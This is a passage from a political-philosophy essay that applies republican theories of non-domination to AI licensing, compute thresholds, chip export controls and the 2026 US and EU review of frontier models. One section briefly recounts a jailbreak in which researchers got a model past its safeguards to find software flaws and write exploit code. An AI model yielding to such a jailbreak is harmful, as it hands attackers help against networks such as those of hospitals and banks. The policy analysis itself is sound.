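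The example so far understates domination under the license. Pettit argues that laws kept in place by a powerful elite cannot really guard people against domination, because people are then safe only while the elite stays benevolent. An authority that answered to nobody could stop protecting the 20 million from the company whenever it liked. If that raises their score under the license from 2 to 6, the license's total rises to 280 million and the break-even point moves from 25 million people to 50 million. So even someone willing to trade one kind of domination for another has a special reason to distrust an unchecked protector.

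Somebody who treats non-domination as a constraint would ask whether the authority would have unchecked power over people's basic liberties, instead of doing these sums. If it would, the state may not create it, whether the company would otherwise dominate 20 million people or 30 million. They could use the forecasts to see what they would give up by refusing, but not to decide whether creating the authority is permissible. The court in the third row matters to them for a different reason, because a strong enough court would mean the authority's power was no longer unchecked.

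What they should do instead depends on what the constraint forbids. If it forbids only domination by the state, as a follower of Nozick might prefer, the government may leave the market open even if the company comes to dominate 90 million people. Forst's principle gives stronger grounds for objecting to the open market, because the company's power rests on laws of property and contract, and the people who depend on the company could reasonably reject laws that left them at its mercy. Pettit quotes Forst as giving the worst off "a qualified veto-right" when an arrangement violates their basic standing as equals. Forst would probably have to reject both policies and look for another, such as a license that the public controlled.

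### Can anyone measure domination?

The result in the example depended mostly on the scores of 2 for the license and 8 for the company, and there is no obvious way to check either number. Pettit lists five ways the domination of a single choice can vary, so two people could easily agree on all the facts about an AI authority and still give it different scores.

Pettit's list includes how "psychologically congenial" an agent finds interfering, which he says can affect the agent's ability to interfere. If a director who hated interfering therefore had less power, evidence of good character would also be evidence of less power. That is hard to square with Pettit's view that Torvald could not make Nora freer by being nicer. A republican who wants to keep that view should leave this item off the list, or count reluctance only where it is so deep that the director really could not interfere.

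Even if everyone agreed on the scores, adding them up would give strange results. If 100 million adults each have a neighbor who can slightly annoy them at will, at a score of 0.1 each, the total is 10 million. Enslaving 1 million people, at a score of 10 each, gives the same total, but it is surely worse.

We could give more weight to severe domination, for example by squaring each score before adding. The license would then total 400 million and the open market 1.28 billion, so the license would be clearly better on the same forecasts. Whether to square the scores depends on a moral judgment about how much worse it is to be completely at someone's mercy than slightly so, and we can't settle it with evidence about power.

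Pettit asks whether everyone passes the eyeball test, and so has the equal status of a free person, rather than adding up scores. If a score of 3 or less passes, everyone passes under the license, while 20 million people fail in the open market. If only a score of 1 or less passes, all 100 million fail under the license. So under this method, the choice between the license and the open market depends almost entirely on where the passing score is set.

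Southwood (2015), in *Republican Justice*, doubts that there is a suitable line. Equal status is not enough, since people would also be equal if none of them had any freedom. An authority with complete power over everyone's use of AI could treat everyone alike in that sense. But if we also require a minimum level of protection, some people above the minimum can still have more protection than others. Southwood gives the example of full-time workers who have more protection under labor law than casual workers. If both groups pass the test, Pettit has to call them equally free, though the full-time workers seem less dominated.

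McBride also argues that it isn't clear what it means to promote freedom, rather than just honor it, if nobody measures how much freedom a policy adds. A follower of Kant could use the eyeball test too, and treat it as a standard the state must meet for every person. Pettit's view becomes more like Forst's as it relies less on totals.

McBride also defends Pettit against the charge that he ignores the separateness of persons, which was Nozick's complaint about the mob. McBride thinks the charge fits utilitarians, who add up happiness, better than Pettit, who cares about the freedom of distinct individuals. This defense works only if Pettit refuses to add up people's freedom in the same way. In the first version of the example, anyone who chose by the totals would leave 20 million people at a company's mercy to spare everybody much milder domination.

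### One good among several

Even if we could measure domination perfectly and found less of it in the open market, we might still want the license if it would prevent a great many deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes republican freedom as one good among others, and says republicans still have work to do on how much weight to give it.

Pettit agrees that non-domination is not the only value in ethics or politics, but suggests that it may be the only one a theory of the just state needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues partly that political doctrines work best when they concentrate on a few values that serve a wide range of needs. For instance, a state that wanted nobody to live at an employer's mercy would also have to address poverty and poor health.

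A theory built on non-domination may leave too much out. Southwood imagines two people who are both secure against domination, but one is much richer because his grandparents were rich. The difference seems unfair even if the richer person has no power over the poorer one. Similarly, if AI made a few families enormously rich but the law stopped them from dominating anybody, other people could still reasonably complain about their own share. McBride adds that such a theory might neglect health, wealth and personal autonomy.

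A republican can admit these other goods without changing how they count domination. If the license in the example delayed a cancer treatment and 50,000 people died as a result, that would be a strong reason against the license, but it would not add to the 200 million. If the open market made the average person twice as rich, its total would stay at 160 million unless the money changed who had power over whom. The money might do that if people who depended on the company could now afford to leave their jobs. The republican should then lower the total because those people had gained a way out, not because they were better off.

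So good results for people's welfare make no difference to the goal view's verdict on domination, while evidence about power can reverse it.

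## What would make AI licensing or compute control non-arbitrary?

An AI licensing agency can have a lot of power without dominating anyone, as long as something outside the agency controls how it uses that power. Republican theorists disagree about what kind of control is required. Frank Lovett thinks clear rules can be enough if they reliably bind officials, while Pettit thinks the people who live under the rules must control them.

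### Good rules or public control?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Lovett's account, power is non-arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The controls must also be resilient, so a rule that officials would drop in the next crisis does little to make power non-arbitrary. The public control that Pettit requires can be direct or indirect.

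We can see the difference by changing Pettit's story about the drinks cupboard. In the original, Bob withholds Andrea's key on her instructions, so he is not her master. Now suppose a town council puts Bob in charge of her cupboard, and Andrea has no vote in council elections. A published rule tells him to return the key on 24 hours' notice, and a court will enforce it. Andrea can predict what Bob will do and has no reason to flatter him. Lovett could say that nobody dominates her, but Pettit would say that the council does. They would disagree in the same way about a precise AI safety standard written by a board of unelected experts, if the courts enforced it to the letter but the public had no way to change it.

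Neither account rules out discretion. Congress lets the Federal Reserve use its judgment about interest rates, and republicans don't think this makes Americans less free, provided the Fed has to answer for whether it pursues its known goals by permitted means. Under the same condition, an AI agency could judge whether a model is dangerous.

Arbitrary power is different from unjust or foolish power. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. A director who could refuse anyone a license, but only ever refused dangerous models, would have unchecked power and never make an arbitrary decision. A legislature that the public fully controlled could ban a harmless technology by mistake without its power being arbitrary. We should therefore judge whether an agency's power is arbitrary by its statute and by the control that courts and voters have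 over it, not by whether its decisions were wise.

In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba explains Pettit's idea of control as influence plus direction. You influence a decision if your input makes a difference to it, but you control it only if your input also pushes it the way you want. If people complained that AI approvals were too slow and the licensing agency responded by raising its fees, they would have influence without control. Dzoba thinks Pettit's own institutions leave ordinary citizens in something like this position, because legislators are so much more powerful than the people who elect them. He would give citizens more direct ways to check officials. With AI, a large enough petition might force the agency to reconsider a rule.

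### Three powers a state can have

Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens.

"Corralling" power is the power to force people to live under a state or to stop them from leaving it. The remedy is a constitutional right to leave. A government that forbade its AI researchers to emigrate, in case they took their knowledge to a rival, would be using this power. A worldwide AI treaty also raises a problem, because a developer who left one country would face the same law in the next. Pettit doesn't blame any state for everyone having to live under some state, because he regards that as a historical necessity. Governments that chose to adopt one AI law for the whole world could not claim that necessity.

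Discriminatory power is the power to treat similar people differently at will. Pettit's remedy is the rule of law, under which laws should be general and fairly stable, different agencies should interpret them alike, and people should be able to know, understand and follow them. He thinks this will probably work only if independent courts and other centers of power can check one another. An AI agency would have discriminatory power if its safety standard were so vague that it could find any developer in breach and choose which ones to pursue.

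Even a state that treats everyone alike may be able to impose whatever laws it wants, which Pettit calls discretionary power. Such a state could forbid everyone to publish AI research, and equal treatment would not protect them. The remedy is democratic control, in which citizens choose their lawmakers, supervise other appointments, and challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

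Pettit uses the tough-luck test to check that all this protects each person, and not just the people as a whole. A decision can pass even if some officials are hostile. Suppose a director hates a company's founder and is glad to refuse the company a license. The refusal can still pass if the model failed a published test and the agency would have refused anyone else's model with the same result. The founder may wrongly believe that the grudge was decisive, and may go on campaigning against the decision.

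The test is hard to apply to AI licensing because there are so few frontier developers. An agency that decides thousands of driving license applications leaves a record that shows whether it treats similar people alike, but an agency with five applicants a year may never see two similar cases. A law can also single out one company without naming it, by applying to a combination of features that only that company's model has.

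Equal treatment may not be enough. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) quote Pettit's further requirement that a decision should not be due to the special influence of people who are richer or "closer to the corridors of power". If the largest AI companies had lobbied for an expensive testing rule because their small rivals couldn't afford it, the small companies would have reason to think they had lost through more than bad luck, even if the rule applied to everyone equally.

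### A checklist for a licensing body

These remedies suggest seven things to look for in an AI licensing law.

| What the law should provide | What officials could do without it |
|---|---|
| **Statutory basis:** the legislature defines which models need a license and what the agency may do | Extend their own power to new models or people |
| **Published criteria:** applicants can find out in advance what they must show | Change the standard to fit the applicant |
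| **Reasons:** the agency explains each decision in public as far as it safely can | Hide a grudge behind expert judgment |
| **Equal treatment:** applicants can cite earlier decisions, and the agency must follow them or explain why not | Favor their friends |
| **Independent appeal:** a body outside the agency can reverse its decisions | Have the last word on their own mistakes |
| **Time limits:** decisions have deadlines and emergency orders expire | Refuse by never answering, or make a temporary ban permanent |
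| **Legislative override:** the legislature can change the rules or abolish the agency | Carry on after the public has turned against them |

Lovett's account supports most of this list, because most of it makes rules effective and well known. Pettit's account requires the statutory basis and the override for the added reason that they connect the agency to voters. But the legislature should override the agency only through general laws. If it could grant or refuse individual licenses, companies would have to flatter legislators instead of officials.

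There needs to be a consequence if the agency misses its deadline for deciding on a license. The law could let the applicant go straight to a court, which could order the agency to decide. That would be safer than treating the agency's silence as approval. Many licensing laws could do that, but it would be reckless for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

The appeal is the hardest item to get right. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that a right to challenge officials is enough. They give the example of American police officers, who may search people on "reasonable suspicion". Citizens can contest a search, but the standard is so vague that authorities often defer to the police. Similarly, if an AI law let the agency refuse any model that posed an "unacceptable risk", judges with no technical training would probably defer to the agency's experts. An appeal body would need its own experts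 and the power to decide the case afresh.

The right to appeal should also extend beyond developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that opportunities to contest decisions must be equally open to everyone. Members of the public may have more to fear from a license the agency grants than from one it refuses, for example if the license lets a company take over a service they cannot do without. If only rejected developers could appeal, nobody could challenge the decision to grant it.

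The number of conditions a law meets is a poor measure of how non-arbitrary it is, because some conditions depend on others. If no one can appeal its decisions, an agency can publish excellent criteria and ignore them. A law that lacks only a deadline is much closer to being non-arbitrary than one that lacks only a right of appeal.

### Fixed thresholds

A limit of 10²⁶ operations on a training run seems to leave officials little to decide. A developer can estimate in advance whether a run will exceed the limit, and an official who dislikes the developer can't change the number of operations. Both *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommend using a threshold as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Republicans have their own reason to like filters, since officials have no power over people whose projects stay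 below the threshold.

Unfortunately, a compute threshold can also miss very capable models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same figure as its threshold, so its testing program would miss those models. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that the news was also bad for international agreements, because some plans assume that inspectors can monitor every computing cluster large enough to be dangerous.

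Legislators could lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals because it thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. But each reduction brings more people under the agency's power. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. To keep covering the same models, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. If this went on, the law would eventually cover universities and hobbyists, and it would be much harder to say that it left ordinary people's freedom of inquiry alone.

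Somebody also has to decide when to change the threshold. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold but gives no formula for them. Experts disagree even about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites researchers who wanted to raise the EU's figure from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the opposite of what Anthropic recommends for its own regulators. Because there are so few developers, an official who could pick any number in between might be able to exempt a friend's model or catch a critic's. Requiring the legislature to approve each change would prevent this, though it might be too slow.

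Officials could instead measure something closer to what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that this misses what a model learns in the second stage, when developers reward it for solving problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his example that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also easily make the loss look worse. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These seem to be better measures of danger, but applying them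 would require more judgment, which would restore some of the discretion that the threshold removed.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which uses of computing power count as improving AI. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. The simplest option was to count everything an AI company does, but they chose a narrower definition, partly so that companies could still do safety research. They accepted that its boundaries would be fuzzy and preferred to count too much rather than too little. Such a broad rule leaves less room for favoritism but restricts more harmless work, which should bother a libertarian more than a republican.

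Even when a threshold is perfectly clear, someone has to check the figures developers report. Ansari found that European, American and British regulators all relied on what developers told them. If the agency can investigate only a few developers, it could choose the ones that criticize it.

### Secret tests

An agency that tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon has good reasons to keep the questions secret. Developers could train a model to pass a published test, and the questions might help an attacker. But Lovett requires the standard to be common knowledge, which a secret standard cannot be, and people cannot effectively contest a result they aren't allowed to examine.

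School examinations are a partial model. Students know the syllabus and the pass mark, but not the questions, and they can ask a second examiner to check their marks. The agency could likewise publish which abilities it tests for and what result leads to a refusal. If a developer appealed, a judge and a lawyer with security clearance could see the test itself.

That would protect developers more than the public, who would still have to trust the agency when it said a model was safe. An assessment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, suggests how an outside body could help. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR kept the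 right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers could therefore see how much they were taking on trust, though they still couldn't check the conclusions. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A government could give more than one outside body the right to inspect its secret tests and publish disagreements. That right would have to be in law, because an inspector who needs the agency's permission has a reason to soften criticism.

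### People with no vote

Americans can vote against a government whose chip controls they dislike, but a university in Shanghai that can't buy the chips has no vote in the United States. By Lovett's account, the American government could by itself make its power over foreign buyers much less arbitrary by publishing its criteria, applying them consistently and letting those buyers appeal to American courts. By Pettit's account, the buyers would still be subject to a power they didn't control.

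It isn't obvious, however, that refusing to sell someone a chip is interference. In a footnote, Pettit says he thinks a state that refuses to let foreigners in does not dominate them in any straightforward sense, because it isn't imposing its law on them, though he allows that republicans may have grounds for demanding that certain states admit certain people. An export ban also leaves foreigners living under their own laws, but unlike a closed border, it can stop a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer even when both are foreign. Ansari notes that the American controls extend to chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

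The case would be clearer if chips needed continuing permission to run. Ansari describes a proposal for chips with a "usage allowance" that goes down with each authorized computation. Whoever issued new allowances could shut down computers in other countries, including those that people there needed to work, publish or organize. If those people had no control over that decision and no effective rules constrained it, they would be subject to unchecked power over their basic liberties. Nobody has yet built a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

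Linger (2017) argues in *Resisting the Global Leviathan* that foreign powers can dominate people in two ways. They can pressure the people's own government. For example, a country that needed American chips might change its laws to please Washington, and its citizens' votes would then count for less. Foreign powers can also bypass the government, as when a state closes its borders to everyone with blue eyes, wherever they live. A rule that stopped people of one nationality from renting American computing power would bypass their government in the same way.

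Pettit has suggested that weaker states could form blocs to balance stronger ones, and later that states could agree on a shared framework of rules. Linger thinks neither plan would work, and objects that the second relies on states to keep their word. By Pettit's own reasoning, a powerful state cannot free weaker ones by promising to restrain itself, just as Torvald could not free Nora that way. Linger therefore wants an authority above the state that could discipline governments and multinational companies, with democratic control at every level.

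An authority that could overrule the United States on chips would be extremely powerful, and it is hard to see how billions of people could control it well enough to stop it from becoming a worse master. Blocs of countries seem more realistic, because advanced chipmaking depends on several countries. Those that supply essential machines could demand a say in the rules in return for enforcing them. Countries that only buy chips have less to bargain with and might gain more from a rival supplier, but this would make them freer by weakening the controls, so their freedom conflicts with keeping the controls effective.

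### Could automatic rules replace officials?

Sparks and Jayaram think republicans should want to replace officials' judgment with automated systems. A traffic camera, for example, applies the same rule to every driver, and drivers can't influence it with charm. They argue that even a system that only carried out its designers' will would be an improvement. They quote Lovett's point that once there are public rules, weaker people "know exactly where they stand" and don't need to curry favor with the powerful. To make a system serve the public instead of its designers, they would want the people's representatives or their delegates to adopt it, its decisions to depend only on factors that everyone can accept, and citizens to be able to appeal.

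In AI licensing, this would work best for approvals. A system could immediately approve any project below the published limits, so no official could ask for a favor in return. Refusals are harder to automate because nobody has found a simple rule for identifying dangerous models. If the agency used an AI system to make that judgment, it might run into the problem Rost described, that people can't control a decision they can't assess.

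Some of the proposals Ansari describes would automate enforcement as well, with chips that stop running when they reach a limit. Automation could protect developers from a spiteful official, but someone would still set the limit and might be able to change it for everyone at once, which could make it easier for a tyrant to control everyone's computers. Such chips could also weaken popular resistance, the republicans' last safeguard against a tyrannical government. Resistance often succeeds because soldiers, police officers and clerks refuse to carry out their orders, and a government that could enforce its rules through chips would need fewer people to obey it.

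## Do the AI approval systems of 2026 meet those conditions?

The United States has no law that requires a license for AI, but since June 2026 its government has decided when some of the most capable models could be released to the public. This informal system fails almost every condition on the list. The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger formal powers but comes much closer to meeting them.

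### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had remarkable hacking abilities. Officials drafted an executive order in response, and the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch President Trump sign it in May. About three hours before the ceremony, the White House cancelled it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had phoned Trump that morning and passed on a worry from some in the industry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement.

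Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. The part of Executive Order 14409 that deals with frontier models, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four main elements:

- Officials must create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
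- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The draft had allowed 90 days.
- Developers and the government choose those partners together.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The last clause means only that officials cannot use this part of the order as their authority for licensing. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and under a third, the order gives no one rights they can enforce in court. A company that had to seek permission under another law could therefore not rely on the licensing disclaimer to resist.

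### The export order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He ordered it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access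 to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the government's case as Sacks described it. Sacks said that a highly credible partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

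Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, but the government never published findings that would let anyone check them.

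Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. It trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos, but only for organizations listed in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, computing power for its tests, and staff to work on shared priorities.

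OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos partly returned. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company said that it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". About 20 organizations got access. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the White House had approved them, the list was secret, and nobody else could apply to join it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

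### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary review. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. A few days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. This would free many small developers from the review, but they could not read the rule to check whether they qualified.

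The framework's secrecy gave large companies an advantage. In September, Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

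At the end of September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Nobody announced a means of enforcing these promises, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment was about how companies should behave, so keeping every promise would not have protected a company from an unexpected letter.

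### How the American system scores

The export order and the request to OpenAI need separate scores, because only the first was a legal command.

| Condition | Order on Fable and Mythos | Request to limit GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Disputed | None needed for a request |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Reasons | No specific concern in the letter | No formal decision to explain |
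| Equal treatment | Outsiders cannot check | Outsiders cannot check |
| Independent appeal | Limited, and no ruling in the one suit described below | Nothing to appeal against |
| Time limits | None: it applied "until further notice" | None that bound the government |
| Legislative override | Congress could act, but the president could veto its bill | The same |

The order's legal basis is in serious dispute. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights or source code, and that regulators have treated similar cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The House of Representatives had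 passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

A court might have settled the matter, but Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued on June 23, dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future challengers will also face an obstacle, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the general statutes on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, as the text on GovInfo shows. A judge could still consider whether the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but could not apply the usual test of whether an agency's decision was reasonable.

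The Commerce Department also did not need other officials to agree to the license requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that nobody had carried out an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary application for an export license goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. The Commerce Department could therefore create the license requirement more easily than it could have granted Anthropic a license.

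The order passes Pettit's tough-luck test if Anthropic had good reason to regard it as bad luck and not hostility. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company a few months earlier, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But officials restricted OpenAI's next model only two weeks later, which suggests they were worried about the technology and not just one company. Steptoe quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, as saying he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

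His uncertainty matters more than the answer. If the department had published a standard for jailbreaks, Anthropic could have checked its treatment against it. Without one, Anthropic could not tell whether the department was acting on a grudge or an honest judgment, and the next company will have the same problem.

### Who lost freedom?

Most of Fable's users lost little, because Anthropic's older models still worked and so did its rivals', some of which were nearly as good. Others lost more. Legion told the court that losing access threatened its survival as a business, and the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from a model that some of them had presumably helped to build. But temporarily losing one AI system doesn't deprive many people of a basic liberty.

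The power to choose who gets a model early is more troubling. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. It also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of releasing it. Either would turn power over a few developers into power over political speech, which the republican objection requires.

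We can only predict whether this administration would do such things, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell even whether it could. A company might refuse an improper demand and publicize it, as OpenAI publicized the request to delay GPT-5.6, but if it expects to need approval for its next model, it has a reason to keep quiet.

The power does have limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, notes in *Fable 6 The Return of the King* that Anthropic released a less capable model, Sonnet 5, apparently without asking anyone, and that nobody objected. He expects developers to need approval only when a release poses a plausible risk. But officials still decide which risks are plausible.

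### Is imperfect oversight better than none?

The government had good reason to worry about models like Mythos. Anthropic itself believed that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak gave everyone those abilities, criminals could attack hospitals and banks long before a legislature agreed on which models to regulate.

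Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the original draft order on similar grounds in May. They admitted that a secret benchmark and government-approved partners would let officials pick winners and losers, and that a voluntary scheme could become a model for a compulsory one. They accepted these drawbacks because they expected that, even without the order, officials would get access to models through private conversations and improvise under pressure after a serious incident. They preferred a mild process that people could challenge and improve to an indiscriminate one later.

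Events in June partly supported them. The government did improvise, and the result was much harsher than the draft order. But by then Trump had signed a version of the order they wanted, so having a voluntary process on paper did not prevent a panic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, takes this as proof that the voluntary approach failed by its own standards. That is a little unfair, since officials had until August to design the review and had not finished when the Amazon report reached them.

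A republican can accept that imperfect oversight may be better than none, and an emergency might explain why Lutnick acted on a Friday evening without a hearing. But urgency does not explain why he set no expiry date for the order, or why the government had still not published its review framework more than two months after finishing it.

### A justified order can still be arbitrary

If Sacks was right that the jailbreak would have let an amateur shut down a power station, the order may have prevented a disaster, and Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable without being told to. Lutnick's power would still have been arbitrary, because he could have sent the same letter about a harmless jailbreak, which is what he did if Anthropic's account is correct.

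An agency subject to court review could also misjudge a jailbreak, but Anthropic could make it defend its decision before a court with the power to correct it. Evidence about the jailbreak therefore helps us judge whether the order was a good decision, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should have had the power to issue it alone.

An emergency power could meet more of the conditions if it were designed as Rasser proposes. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews frontier models for 30 days before release and publishes written findings. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days, and courts could review it. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and some monitoring, while only an acute threat would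 justify an emergency order.

The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a temporary order under Rasser's law could have kept the model offline for longer. Republicans should still prefer his law, because the order would have had to rest on findings that Anthropic could contest. Rasser would let orders lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. This protects developers from delay, but it could also release a dangerous model because the agency was short of staff. The law could let a judge briefly extend an order in such a case.

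### Why a request can dominate more than a law

OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks on request. Rasser's compulsory review would last up to 30 days, though he expects most of it to run alongside testing that developers already do. The request looks milder than a compulsory review by the standard of non-interference, because OpenAI was free to refuse.

It is hard to know how free it was. The government had shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary path. A credible threat counts as interference in Pettit's theory, and a request can imply a threat without stating it.

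OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway, out of caution or a wish to be helpful. Even so, an informal request gives a company no standard to meet, no finding to dispute and no order to challenge in court. The company has to work out what officials want, and it may seem prudent to please them in other ways.

Mowshowitz's post discusses a possible example. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, and that the stake could help it secure good relations with the administration. OpenAI may have had better motives, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested an AI fund that would pay dividends to the public. Still, a company that needs officials' goodwill for its products has a reason to make generous offers, much as the slave in the earlier example had a reason to learn his master's moods. It would have less reason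 to make such offers if it could get a license by passing a published test.

### Auditing laboratories

Ball had predicted that the executive order would turn into compulsory licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought even the administration did not know what it would accept. This is worse than a secret standard, because a judge with a security clearance can at least check whether officials followed a secret one.

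He would rather have independent organizations audit the laboratories than have officials approve each model. Companies release models often and change them constantly, so an approval soon goes out of date, while an auditor could examine how a laboratory tests its systems, protects them from theft and supervises the use of AI in its own research. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* announced, so he now works for a company that such audits would cover.)

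On the republican view, this plan's main strength is that no official could delay a release to punish a company. Its weakness is that the auditors would initially judge each company against a safety framework that the company had written. Clear rules would bind the company, which might partly satisfy Lovett, but the company could rewrite them. Pettit would want the public to control the minimum standard, for example through a law that the auditors had to apply.

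Somebody must also choose the auditors. If laboratories choose, they can look for lenient ones. If officials can remove an auditor's accreditation at will, they regain much of the power the plan took from them. Rasser suggests having several competing auditors, which would help limit officials' power but could make it easier for laboratories to find a lenient one. An independent body could assign auditors to laboratories instead.

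### The European powers

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. They must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the threshold for the act's extra duties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

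These are severe penalties, but they come with most of the protections that were missing in Washington:

- **Statutory basis.** The European Parliament and the national governments passed the act, which lists the Commission's powers over these models.
- **Reasons.** The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must usually hear the company first, and in an emergency must hear it soon afterwards.
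- **Appeal.** The EU's courts can annul the Commission's decisions, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

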